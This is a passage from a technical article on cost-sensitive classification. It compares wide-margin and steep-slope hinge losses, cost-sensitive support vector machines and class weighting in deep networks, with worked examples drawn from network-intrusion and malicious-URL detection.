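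The weighted count has the same jumps as the plain one, so it also needs a surrogate. Wang and colleagues propose two. Both leave the loss on ordinary events at max(0, 1 + f) and change it only for attacks:

wide margin: max(0, ρ − f)

steep slope: ρ · max(0, 1 − f).

At ρ = 10, an attack has these losses:

| Score of the attack | Ordinary hinge loss | Wide margin | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|
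| −1 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A missed attack has a loss of at least ρ under either version, so both totals are upper limits on the weighted count. With the wide margin, the loss falls by 1 when an attack's score rises by 1, as in the ordinary loss, but it keeps falling until the score reaches 10. With the steep slope, the loss falls 10 times as fast and stops falling at a score of 1.

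### Learning from one event at a time

The learner starts with all weights at zero. For each event it computes a score, makes its prediction, receives the correct label and works out the loss. If the loss is zero, it leaves the weights alone. Otherwise it moves them a short way in the direction that reduces the loss on that event, a method called online gradient descent. With a learning rate λ, the updates are:

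ordinary event, either version: w ← w − λx

attack, wide margin: w ← w + λx

attack, steep slope: w ← w + λρx.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and ρ = 10, the weights are (0.5, −0.6), and an attack arrives with features (0.6, 0.8). Its score is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.18, so the learner misses it. The wide-margin update adds 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives weights of (0.56, −0.52) and a new score of −0.08, so the learner would still miss the same attack. The steep-slope update adds (0.6, 0.8), which gives weights of (1.1, 0.2) and a score of 0.82, so the learner would catch it.

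The larger step also turns an ordinary event into a false alarm. The event has features (0, 1) and scored −0.6 before the update. It scores −0.52 after the wide-margin step, but 0.2 after the steep-slope step.

If only the same attack kept arriving, the steep-slope learner would stop after two updates, with a score of 1.82. A learner with the ordinary hinge loss would stop after 12, and the wide-margin learner would need 102 to bring the score up to 10. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Online Classification*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call the wide margin's updates more "frequent" and the steep slope's more "aggressive".

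### What the guarantee promises

Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. It compares the learner with a fixed set of weights w, which may be the best set in hindsight. The amount by which the learner's total loss exceeds that of w, called the regret, is at most the length of w times the square root of the number of updates. For the steep slope, each update on an attack counts ρ² times. The square root grows more slowly than the number of events, so the limit on regret per event shrinks as the stream gets longer. Since the loss is an upper limit on the weighted count of errors, the guarantee also limits the cost of the learner's errors.

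The limit is useful only if some linear model has a low hinge loss. The lowest steep-slope loss that a model can reach by giving every event the same score is exactly twice the lower of the two trivial classifiers' costs. If no linear model does better than that, the guarantee does not establish whether the learner will beat a detector that always or never raises an alarm.

For the wide margin, the guarantee can be weaker still. Wang and colleagues assume that feature vectors have a length of at most 1, so an attack can reach a score of 100 only if w has a length of at least 100. Suppose that ρ = 100 in the network example and the learner makes 10,000 updates. The regret term is then 100 times the length of w. Lengthening w by 1 adds 100 to this term and reduces the loss on each of the 100 attacks by at most 1, or 100 in total, so it cannot lower the limit on the cost. That limit is never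 below 10,000, which is what detector A costs without any learning.

Such guarantees also assume a suitable learning rate. For a related algorithm, *A Framework of Sparse Online Learning and Its Applications* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2015) sets the rate from the length of w and the number of events, neither of which a learner knows at the start. The 2012 experiments fixed the rate at 0.2 for the wide margin and 0.1 for the steep slope.

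### The best score at a given probability

We can't tell from the guarantee which decisions the two losses lead to. To find out, suppose that events of a certain kind are attacks with probability p, and that the model can give them any score. The best score is the one with the lowest expected loss.

For the steep slope, the expected loss at scores between −1 and 1 is

p · ρ · (1 − f) + (1 − p) · (1 + f).

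Between −1 and +1, raising the score f by 1 changes the expected loss by (1 − p) − ρp, and scores outside that range only add to the loss. The change is negative when p is above 1/(1 + ρ), so the best score is +1 in that case and −1 when p is below 1/(1 + ρ). The predicted label therefore switches at exactly the cost threshold t*. Lin and colleagues proved this for weighted support vector machines.

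For the wide margin, the expected loss at scores between −1 and ρ is

p · (ρ − f) + (1 − p) · (1 + f).

Raising f by 1 now changes it by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and ρ has dropped out. The best score is ρ if p is above one half and −1 if it is below. At ρ = 100 the best scores are:

| Probability of an attack | Ordinary hinge loss | Wide margin | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
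| 3% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 40% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 60% | +1 | +100 | +1 |

A model flexible enough to reach these scores would make the same decisions with the wide margin as with no costs. The wide margin increases the scores of events that already trigger an alarm, but the model still raises no alarm for an event with a 40% chance of being an attack.

This follows from Scott's general result that, for a convex loss that is smooth at zero, the probability at which the label switches depends only on the slopes of the two classes' losses at a score of zero. Under the steep slope, the attack loss falls ρ times as fast as the ordinary-event loss rises, so the label switches at a probability of 1/(1 + ρ). Under the wide margin, the two slopes are equal in size, so the label switches at one half, wherever the margin lies.

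The same result shows how to have unequal margins without getting the costs wrong. Scott's version keeps ρ · max(0, 1 − f) for attacks and uses (1/γ) · max(0, 1 + γf) for ordinary events. This puts the margin for ordinary events at −1/γ, but the slope at zero is still 1 for any positive γ. Tuning γ to suit imbalanced data therefore leaves the switch at t*. An earlier support vector machine with uneven margins had separate free settings for the slope and the margin, and Scott's condition removes one of them.

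### Why a threshold may come too late for the hinge loss

The table also shows a problem with training on the ordinary hinge loss and moving the threshold afterwards. Events with a 0.5% chance of being attacks and events with a 40% chance both get a score of −1, so no threshold can separate them. Lin and colleagues point out that, with more and more data, a support vector machine flexible enough to approach the ideal scores learns only whether the probability is above or below one half. If the costs require a threshold of 1%, they have to be included in training.

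Lin and colleagues also state that this doesn't apply to logistic regression, which estimates the probability itself, so changing the threshold afterwards is enough. Their argument therefore supports putting the costs into the hinge loss if one has decided to use it, but not preferring it to a loss that yields probabilities. With limited data, the scores of a real support vector machine are more varied than the theory implies, which is why recalibrating them can work.

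They tested the weighted version on simulated data. Positives made up 10% of the population but 40% of the 400 examples, and a false negative cost twice as much as a false positive. The correct weights were 0.12 for positives and 0.36 for negatives. Positives get the smaller weight because the sample multiplies their odds by six, and the cost ratio of 2 offsets only part of that. Simply doubling the weight of the positives would therefore have made the results worse than no weighting. With the correct weights, the boundary between the classes came close to the best possible one, while the unweighted machine's boundary followed the rule with the fewest errors in the distorted sample.

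### What a model of limited capacity can gain

Real models can't give every kind of event its ideal score. Suppose that the only feature in the network data is the length of the connection, and that the attacks are spread like this:

| Connection | Events | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Medium | 97,950 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Long | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

At ρ = 100, the best policy is to raise an alarm on short and long connections. Its 1,960 false alarms cost 1 each and its 10 missed attacks cost 100 each, for a total of 2,960. With the lengths coded as 0, 1 and 2, a linear model can't follow this policy, because its score can only rise or only fall from short to long. It can't flag both short and long connections without also flagging those in between.

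Minimising each loss exactly, with no penalty on the size of the weights, gives these results:

| Model and loss | Short | Medium | Long | Cost at ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ordinary hinge | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10,000 |
| Linear, wide margin | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10,000 |
| Linear, steep slope | −3 | −1 | +1 | 5,940 |
| Flexible, ordinary hinge | +1 | −1 | −1 | 7,020 |
| Flexible, wide margin | +100 | −1 | −1 | 7,020 |
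| Flexible, steep slope | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2,960 |

Without costs, the linear model becomes detector A, and because all its scores are equal, no threshold can improve it much. The steep slope makes the model give up the short connections and catch the 60 attacks among the long ones, which saves about 40% of the cost. Advocates of cost-sensitive training have this kind of case in mind, where the model can't be right everywhere and ρ determines where it is right.

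The wide margin makes no difference here, because it differs from the ordinary hinge loss only in rewarding still higher scores for attacks that already score above 1, and the linear model has no such attacks. It can matter when a model already recognises some attacks. Training then keeps increasing the weights on those attacks' features, which raises the score of anything that shares them, including attacks the model has missed. A flexible model could raise the scores of the recognised attacks alone, so the wide margin changes decisions only when the model is too limited to do that.

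Some of the steep slope's advantage in this example comes from the weakness of the ordinary hinge loss. Logistic regression trained on the same feature without costs would estimate a probability of about 1.5% for long connections and 0.07% for medium ones. With the threshold at 0.99%, it would flag exactly the long connections and also cost 5,940. It would badly underestimate the probability for short connections, at about 0.003% instead of 60%, but here that error makes it no worse than the steep slope. A model that could treat short and long connections separately would save more than either method.

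### Three datasets in twenty orders

Wang and colleagues compared their two algorithms with seven other online learners, including the perceptron, which changes its weights only after a mistake. They used three public datasets and ran each in 20 random orders. The German loan data has 1,000 cases, and covtype has 581,012, split almost equally between two classes. Only w8a, with 1,933 positives among 64,700 cases, is strongly imbalanced.

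These are the results on w8a when the aim was the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. The accuracies can be calculated from those two rates and the class sizes.

| Method on w8a | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 65.7% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| Wide margin | 71.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 94.5% |
| Steep slope | 89.3% | 81.9% | 85.6% | 82.2% |
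| Never alarm | 0% | 100% | 50% | 97.0% |

The steep slope has the best average and the worst accuracy. Compared with the perceptron, it catches about 456 more positives and raises about 6,500 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed positive is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Training treated a missed positive as 32.5 times as bad, which is the ratio of the class sizes.

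The wide margin improves on the perceptron in both sensitivity and specificity, so it must have learned better weights rather than just traded one for the other. Some of this improvement may come simply from using a margin. The passive-aggressive algorithm also uses the hinge loss but ignores costs, and one version of it reached 63.6% sensitivity and 95.8% specificity. The wide margin's sensitivity is 7.5 points higher than that version's, and its specificity is 0.6 points lower.

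For the cost experiments, Wang and colleagues set the cost of a false negative at 0.95 and that of a false positive at 0.05, which makes ρ = 19. They compared the learners only with one another, but the class sizes show what the two trivial classifiers would have cost:

| Data | Never alarm | Always alarm | Perceptron | Wide margin | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 285 | 35 | 114 | 77 | 85 |
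| w8a | 1,836 | 3,138 | 871 | 681 | 652 |
| covtype | 269,136 | 14,886 | 94,564 | 35,545 | 14,752 |

On w8a, both algorithms clearly beat everything else in the comparison, including the two trivial classifiers. On the German data, the best of the nine learners had more than twice the misclassification cost of refusing every applicant. On covtype, the steep slope's cost was less than a sixth of the perceptron's but only 0.9% below that of always raising an alarm. It nearly did that, with a sensitivity of 99.2% and a specificity of 14.5%.

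The comparison is a little unfair to the learners, because their totals include every mistake from the first case onwards, when the weights were still zero, while a rule that always raises the alarm has nothing to learn. This could matter on the German data, which has only 1,000 cases. The wide-margin learner missed about 68 defaulters, and roughly 45 of those misses would have to be early mistakes to explain its whole disadvantage. Early mistakes hardly affect the totals on covtype, which has half a million cases.

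The cost ratio explains more. At ρ = 19 the threshold for accepting an applicant is a 5% chance of being a bad risk, and few applicants are that safe in a dataset where 30% are bad risks. The bank's own matrix implies a more realistic ratio of 5. At that ratio, with a false alarm costing 1, refusing everyone costs 700. The cost-sensitive, wide-margin learner from the experiment on sensitivity and specificity would improve on that, at about 591, but the perceptron would still be worse, at about 812.

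The covtype results also fit the theory. The steep slope switches at 5%, so it should flag nearly everything in balanced data, and it did. The wide margin, which would switch at 50% in a flexible model, had a specificity of 53.5% but missed more positives. The German results fit less well. When ρ rose from 2.3 to 19, the steep slope's sensitivity should have risen, but it fell from 77.7% to 75.1%. At ρ = 19, each update on a positive is 19 times as large as one on a negative, and a thousand cases may be too few for the weights to settle.

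The experiments show that on these data a learner that takes costs into account usually does better than one that doesn't, which advocates of thresholds would also have predicted. They don't show that costs belong in the loss instead of the threshold, because most of the competing methods ignored costs, and Wang and colleagues did not try training one of them as usual and then moving its threshold.

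### Malicious web addresses

Online learning suits detecting malicious web addresses (URLs) because new ones appear all the time. Sahoo, Liu and Hoi (2017) write in *Malicious URL Detection using Machine Learning* that these addresses lead to spam, phishing pages or sites that install malware, and cost billions of dollars a year. Harmless addresses far outnumber them, and somebody has to check each training example by hand.

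*Cost-Sensitive Online Active Learning with application to malicious URL detection* (Zhao and Hoi, 2013) tackles both difficulties. Its learner uses cost-sensitive updates but requests the correct labels for only a few URLs. In a test on a million URLs, it requested about 5,000 labels, or 0.5%. Zhao and Hoi report that it performed better than, or about as well as, online learners that had far more labels.

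The choice of which labels to request matters more when positives are rare. If 1% of the addresses are malicious, a random 5,000 would include only about 50 of them. A common rule favors the addresses the learner is least sure about by requesting a label with probability δ/(δ + |f|), where f is the address's score and δ is a small constant. At δ = 0.01, the learner always requests a label for an address with a score of 0, but does so only about 1% of the time for one with a score of +1 or −1.

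Wang, Wu and colleagues used a ratio of 1 to 99 in a later experiment, with 10,000 malicious and 990,000 normal addresses. They created this imbalance by sampling, because the original collection had roughly balanced classes. The cost-sensitive algorithms had consistently higher balanced accuracy than their ordinary versions. On a similar test with web spam, however, two ordinary second-order methods, which adapt the learning rate to each feature, beat two of the cost-sensitive algorithms.

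Zhao, Zhang and colleagues later added second-order information to the wide-margin and steep-slope updates, so that the learner takes larger steps on weights whose values are less certain. This may help with rare attacks, whose typical features seldom appear. The full version tracks how every pair of features varies together, which is slow when there are millions of features, so they also offer a faster version that tracks each feature separately. *Adaptive robust cost-sensitive online classification algorithm for class-imbalanced datasets*, by Shan, You and colleagues, continued this line of research in 2025.

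*Second-order online active learning and its applications* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative test of the 2013 method. They compared it with their own second-order learner, which ignored costs, on 1,620,187 addresses, again with one malicious address for every 99 normal ones. The cost-ignoring learner had the best accuracy, as expected. The 2013 method overtook it on the average of sensitivity and specificity only when both received more than 10% of the labels, about 20 times the share in Zhao and Hoi's test.

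That comparison mixes two differences, since the 2013 method is cost-sensitive but not second-order. Hao and colleagues also built a cost-sensitive version of their own learner, and comparing it with the ordinary version isolates the effect of the costs more cleanly. The cost-sensitive version did better once the learners received more than about 1% of the labels, or some 16,000 addresses. With fewer labels, weighting the rare class brought no clear advantage.

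## Weights and margins when a model can fit every training example

Class weights multiply a model's errors on the training data, so they have no effect once there are no errors. If a model scores every training attack at 1 or more and every ordinary event at −1 or less, the total steep-slope loss is zero, whether ρ is 2 or 2,000. Researchers call the training data separable when a model of the given kind can score it this way.

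Suppose the network monitor counts failed logins, and in the training data ordinary events have at most 4 and attacks have at least 8. Any boundary between 4 and 8 classifies every training event correctly, so weighting the errors gives no reason to prefer one. The costs still matter, because a later attack may have 5, 6 or 7 failed logins, and at ρ = 100 it would be sensible to put the boundary near 4.

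A support vector machine chooses among the boundaries that separate the classes by penalizing large weights. Its score is f = w · x + b, and the strip between f = −1 and f = +1 is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The smallest weights that fit the data therefore give the widest strip. In the login example, these weights give f = 0.5x − 3, which puts the boundary at x = 6, halfway between the classes, for every ρ.

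### Three cost-sensitive support vector machines

*Cost-sensitive Support Vector Machines* (Masnadi-Shirazi, Vasconcelos and Iranmehr, 2012) compares three ways to account for costs. The simplest is to train an ordinary support vector machine and then move the boundary by setting the alarm threshold to a score other than zero. In the login example, a threshold of −0.5 moves the boundary from 6 to 5.

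This works on separable data, but it can only shift a linear boundary, not turn it. In *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) give an example where the boundary needs to turn. They took two overlapping bell-shaped classes, one spread out mainly along the horizontal axis and the other mainly along the vertical, and computed the straight line with the lowest expected cost at several cost ratios. The slope of the best line changed with the ratio, and the lines for the two most extreme ratios were at right angles. A line fitted without costs kept the same slope at every threshold. Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues point out that recalibrating the scores doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the ranking of the cases.

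The next option is the weighted machine that Lin and colleagues analysed, which gives each class its own penalty. Write C₁ for the cost of a false negative and C₋₁ for the cost of a false positive. Training then minimises

½‖w‖² + C · [C₁ · (total slack of attacks) + C₋₁ · (total slack of ordinary events)].

An event's slack is its hinge loss, the amount by which its score falls short of the margin. C sets how much slack matters compared with keeping the weights small. When the classes overlap, separate penalties for the two classes can rotate the boundary as well as shift it. When the data are separable and C is large, every event's slack is zero and the boundary returns to halfway between the classes.

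Lowering C makes some slack worthwhile, so the penalties affect the boundary again, but not usefully. Suppose the training set has one attack with 8 failed logins and one ordinary event with 4, and let C₋₁ = 1. At C = 0.1 the boundary is at 5.5 for any C₁ above 1, so penalizing a missed attack twice as much as a false alarm has the same effect as penalizing it a thousand times as much. At C = 0.05 the boundary is at 3, and the machine misclassifies the ordinary event, even though any boundary between 4 and 8 would classify both events correctly.

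Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues' own proposal also gives the cheaper class a smaller margin. Attacks must still score at least 1 to avoid a loss, but ordinary events only need to score −κ or less, where

κ = 1/(2C₋₁ − 1).

The machine minimises

½‖w‖² + C · [C₁ · (total slack of attacks) + (1/κ) · (total slack of ordinary events)]

subject to

f ≥ 1 − slack for attacks,

f ≤ −κ + slack for ordinary events,

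with no slack below zero. They require C₋₁ ≥ 1 and C₁ ≥ 2C₋₁ − 1. When both costs are 1, κ is also 1 and the result is the ordinary machine.

Their illustration uses C₁ = 4 and C₋₁ = 2, which makes κ = 1/3. The loss on an attack is 4 · max(0, 1 − f), and the loss on an ordinary event is max(0, 1 + 3f). They plot two separable groups of points. The ordinary machine's line is halfway between the groups, and the new line is three times as far from the nearest positive as from the nearest negative. In the login example, the score would be −1/3 at 4 failed logins and 1 at 8, so the boundary would be at 5.

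This makes the boundary on separable data depend on the costs, but in a strange way. The boundary lies 1/(2C₋₁) of the way from the nearest ordinary event to the nearest attack, and C₁ has no effect. Raising C₋₁, the cost of a false alarm, moves the boundary towards the ordinary events, where it will cause more false alarms. Doubling both costs also moves the boundary, even though only their ratio matters to the decision. Costs of 2 and 1 put the login boundary at 6, costs of 4 and 2 put it at 5, and costs of 8 and 4 put it at 4.5.

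### Does the loss give the cost-optimal rule?

According to Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues, their derivation guarantees that the best classifier under this loss follows the cost-optimal rule, which raises an alarm when the probability of an attack is above C₋₁/(C₁ + C₋₁). For costs of 4 and 2, that threshold is 1/3. The claim is easy to check in the same way as for the wide margin and steep slope. If an event has probability p of being an attack, its expected loss at scores between −1/3 and 1 is

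p · 4(1 − f) + (1 − p) · (1 + 3f).

Raising f by 1 changes the expected loss by −4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 7p. Scores outside the range from −1/3 to 1 only add to the loss, so the best score is 1 when p is above 3/7 and −1/3 when p is below it, which means the label switches at about 43% rather than 33%.

An event with a 40% chance of being an attack falls between the two. An alarm has an expected cost of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and silence has an expected cost of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the detector should raise the alarm. The loss favours silence:

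| Score | Loss if an attack | Loss if ordinary | Expected loss at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 4 | 2.40 |
| −1/3 | 5.33 | 0 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 8 | 0 | 3.20 |

The last row shows where the derivation goes wrong. The derivation assumes the best score is either +1 or −1, and the switch between those two comes at 1/3. But a model can also output −1/3, which the smaller margin makes a better score than −1 for any event that might be an attack.

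For other costs, the label switches at (2C₋₁ − 1)/(C₁ + 2C₋₁ − 1). This equals the intended threshold only when C₋₁ = 1, where the margins are equal and the method reduces to separate penalties. Otherwise the effective cost ratio is C₁/(2C₋₁ − 1), which is always more than half the intended ratio, so the error is limited. With costs of 200 and 2, the threshold is 1.5% instead of 0.99%.

Scott (2012), in *Calibrated asymmetric surrogate losses*, writes the earlier result about slopes at zero as a formula, which leads to the same answer. The label switches at the probability α for which

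α · (slope of the attack loss at zero) + (1 − α) · (slope of the ordinary-event loss at zero) = 0.

Here the slopes are −4 and 3, so α = 3/7. Scott doesn't apply the formula to this loss. The article instead lists earlier work by Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos on cost-sensitive support vector machines among methods whose losses lead to the right decisions, and treats their good results as evidence that this property helps in practice.

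The repair also follows from Scott's condition for unequal margins. Replacing the factor 1/κ in the optimisation problem with C₋₁ reduces the slope for ordinary events from 3 to 2, and the label then switches at 1/3. The margins don't change, so the boundary doesn't move on separable data.

### Unequal margins as a moved boundary

The new machine is closer to the older two than its derivation suggests. Define a rescaled score g by

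f = [(1 + κ) · g + (1 − κ)] / 2.

When f is 1, g is 1, and when f is −κ, g is −1, so the unequal margins for f become equal margins for g. Putting g into the optimisation problem turns it into a machine with separate penalties of C₁ and 1/κ and a slightly different C. The only other change is the place of the boundary, since f = 0 corresponds to

g = −(1 − κ)/(1 + κ).

Training with unequal margins therefore gives the same detector as training with separate penalties and then moving the boundary. At κ = 1/3 the threshold for g is −0.5, the same threshold that moved the ordinary machine's boundary from 6 to 5 in the login example. On separable data with a large C, the penalties have no effect, so unequal margins only move the boundary, an approach Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues call naive.

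They give another reason their method should help with rare classes. Only some of the training events, the support vectors, determine the boundary, and when one class is rare, most of these belong to the common class. In their analysis, κ reduces the number of support vectors from the common class by penalizing their coefficients. But they also note that the coefficients of the two classes must have the same total, so a penalty on one total is equally a penalty on the other. The larger penalty 1/κ on the slack of common-class events is a more likely reason for the reduction, since it leaves fewer of them inside the margin. In their test, with 211 negatives to each positive, the two classes had nearly equal numbers of support vectors only when κ had fallen to about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

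### A checkerboard with one positive per thousand negatives

Rarity and cost are still good reasons to move the boundary towards the common class. Suppose 10 attacks are scattered evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, and 10,000 ordinary events are scattered evenly between −1 and 0. The true border is at 0. On average, the nearest ordinary event is 0.0001 from the border and the nearest attack is about 0.09 from it. A boundary halfway between these two points is at about 0.045 and will miss roughly 4.5% of later attacks. With κ = 0.01, the boundary would be at about 0.0008 and would miss about 0.1%.

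Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues show the same effect on a checkerboard, where the two classes occupy alternating squares and there are 1,000 negatives for every positive. Moving the boundary left it too far inside the positives' squares, and so did using separate penalties of 100 and 1. They then kept C₁ at 100 and reduced κ in steps. The result was close to the true pattern at κ = 0.01 but favoured the common class again at κ = 0.001.

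The penalties explain the reversal. At κ = 0.001, the penalty on slack is 1,000 for a negative and only 100 for a positive, which breaks the rule that C₁ must be at least 1/κ. At κ = 0.01, the most successful setting, both penalties are 100. The rescaling then gives an ordinary machine with no cost weighting and a threshold shifted to −0.98, almost at the edge of the negatives' margin. Moving the boundary of an ordinary machine can therefore solve the checkerboard, provided that C and the threshold are well chosen. With these settings, the loss would switch labels at a probability of 50%, but this does no harm on a checkerboard because the probability at every location is 0 or 1.

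### The benchmark results

Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues compare the three machines on 21 datasets, three of which came with known costs. On the German loans, the expected costs were 0.26 for the moved boundary, 0.60 for separate penalties and 0.25 for unequal margins. In the same order, they were 0.09, 0.10 and 0.09 on heart disease, and 0.054, 0.054 and 0.045 on KDD 99, a set of over five million network connections. Attacks outnumber normal connections in KDD 99 by about four to one, so normal connections are the rare class.

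For 17 datasets without known costs, they summarised the errors over a range of thresholds, once where sensitivity was at least 90% and once where specificity was. Unequal margins had the best or equal best result in all 34 comparisons. These are some of the results at high sensitivity, where lower is better:

| Data | Negatives per positive | Moved boundary | Separate penalties | Unequal margins |
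|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Covertype | 211 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| SIAM11 | 716 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| SIAM1 | 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Most of the improvement comes from the separate penalties. This measure already covers many thresholds, so moving the boundary could not have produced the improvement. This supports the view that costs can change what a machine learns. Unequal margins usually add only a small further gain, and SIAM1 has only about 14 positives, so a difference of 0.01 there means little. The tables do not show how much the results varied between runs.

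The rescaling gives another reason to doubt that further gain. For every machine with unequal margins, some machine with separate penalties ranks the cases identically, so the two make the same errors across the whole range of thresholds, and the new method can't have a real advantage on this measure. It had one more setting to tune, so the search tried more combinations of penalties, which probably explains its repeated narrow wins. The 0.60 on the German loans also looks like a failure of the search, because setting the separate penalties to the same value gives an ordinary machine, which had a cost of 0.26 with its boundary moved.

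The last test used the charity's donor records, with a separate cost for each person. Unequal margins made $14,205 and separate penalties made $14,008. Moving the ordinary machine's boundary resulted in mailing everyone, which made $10,560. The best κ was 0.97, so the margins were almost equal. Zadrozny and Elkan had made $15,329 by modeling the probability and the amount of a gift separately.

### How weights fade in neural networks

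Large neural networks can fit almost any training set perfectly, so separable data are normal for them. They usually train with cross-entropy, which for an attack with score f is log(1 + e^(−f)). This loss never quite reaches zero, so one might expect class weights to keep working. But when f is large the loss is close to e^(−f), and

ρ · e^(−f) = e^(−(f − ln ρ)).

A weight of ρ therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln ρ (4.6 for ρ = 100) from the attack's score. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by making all its scores larger, so a fixed difference of 4.6 matters less and less.

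In the login example, take one attack with 8 failed logins, one ordinary event with 4, and a score that rises by w with each failed login. The boundary depends on w as follows:

| Rise in score per failed login | Boundary when training with ρ = 100 | Boundary after ordinary training, alarm at t* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.54 | 5.08 |
| 50 | 5.95 | 5.91 |
| 500 | 5.995 | 5.99 |

The last column shows that the theoretical threshold loses its effect in the same way. Very large positive or negative scores correspond to probabilities of almost 1 or 0, so hardly any event in the gap gets a probability near 1%. Anyone who adjusts the threshold instead of the loss therefore still needs to recalibrate the network, or search for a threshold, using cases the network has not trained on.

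Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of example weights fades in realistic networks. Their idea came from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear models trained with cross-entropy on separable data. According to the theorem, as training continues, the decision boundary approaches that of a hard-margin support vector machine, which depends only on where the training points lie, not on their weights.

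In their main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the network labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation. On average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given photograph, compared with 78% of models that had the same weight and different random starting points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prediction for each weighting was a majority vote of nine networks, but the weights clearly made little difference.

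Byrd and Lipton also tested the weights with 5% of the training photographs given the wrong label. With correct labels, the weights might have had little effect because each photograph shows either a cat or a dog, so no trade-off is necessary. With the wrong labels added, a photograph that looks like a cat has a 5% chance of being labelled "dog", so with a weight above 19 on dogs, calling every photograph a dog minimises the expected weighted error. The networks memorised the wrong labels instead, and the weights still had little effect.

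How quickly the weights lose their effect depends on the task. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning. Training on such a task usually takes three or four passes through the data, but the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 to settle. Many networks in practical use will have stopped training long before the weights lost their effect.

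An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights within the network, restored some of the costs' effect by stopping the scores from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and does not limit the scores, restored none of it. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result unsatisfying because it makes the effect of the costs depend on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and they ask how to choose that strength. The support vector machine in the login example has the same problem, since its boundary depended on C and not on the cost ratio.

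Deleting examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the resulting imbalance clearly changed the predictions, and weights failed to correct it. The example with 10 attacks and 10,000 ordinary events on a line suggests why. Counting each ordinary event as a thousandth leaves the one nearest the attacks where it is, but deleting all except 10 ordinary events will usually remove it, which moves the halfway boundary back to about 0. So weighting and deleting, though equivalent in principle for a model that estimates the true probabilities, are not equivalent for one that fits every training example.

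Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formally explained the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, based on the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach and the margins it leaves.

### Changing margins or scores instead

If the effect of weights fades because they only subtract a constant from the score, a lasting correction has to work differently. Several proposals from around 2019 to 2021 changed the margins or the scores, with mixed success in making the correction last.

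In 2019 Cao and colleagues proposed the label-distribution-aware margin loss, which requires a margin for each class inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class's size. With 100 attacks and 99,900 ordinary events, the attacks' margin would be about 5.6 times as large. Menon and colleagues proposed logit adjustment, which adjusts each class's score (its logit) by the logarithm of the class's frequency, either during training or afterwards. Alsulaimawi (2026) notes in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* that with two classes, making the adjustment after training is the same as moving the threshold.

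For the running example, the adjustment is ln 999, or 6.9. Both methods change the score by a fixed amount, so if scores can grow without limit, the effect fades, as a weight's does. Either method may still help if training stops early or the scores are limited.

The vector-scaling loss of Kini and colleagues adds a multiplier. For an event with label y it is

ω · log(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δ·y·f)),

where ω, ι and Δ can each differ between the classes. The weight ω and the shift ι fade, but Δ multiplies the score and grows with it. If Δ is 1 for attacks and 3 for ordinary events, the boundary in the login example approaches 5 as the scores grow, the same place where the support vector machine with κ = 1/3 puts it.

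Δ alone would give the wrong decisions where the classes overlap. It makes the loss on ordinary events three times as steep at zero, so by Scott's formula the predicted label would switch at an attack probability of 75%. Dividing the ordinary events' loss by 3 brings the switch back to 50%, and a weight of ρ on attacks then moves it to t*. The multiplier is therefore used for events that the model can separate, while the weights correct its decisions on the rest.

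*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) makes similar criticisms of the earlier methods. It notes that class weights are weak on separable data, and that other changes to the margin may not lead to the best balanced decisions even with two classes. It mainly criticises logit adjustment, in which practitioners often multiply the correction by a tunable number τ. The paper proves that when τ is not 1, the loss does not lead to the decisions with the best balanced accuracy.

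In the running example, a model trained with logit adjustment raises an alarm when the odds of an attack exceed (1/999)^τ, so choosing τ amounts to choosing a cost ratio of 999^τ. At τ = 1 the ratio is 999, which balances the classes, and at τ = 0.5 it is about 32. A team that wants ρ = 100 should set τ to about 0.67. Tuning τ sets a cost ratio even when nobody intends to choose one, as balancing the classes does.

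### When training stops short of a perfect fit

Networks trained without class weights tend to fit the rare class last. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 two-class datasets and tracked each class separately. Specificity on the training data reached at least 99% within three passes, while sensitivity often fell to zero before it began to rise. The networks eventually fitted the rare training cases too, but performed much worse on new rare cases.

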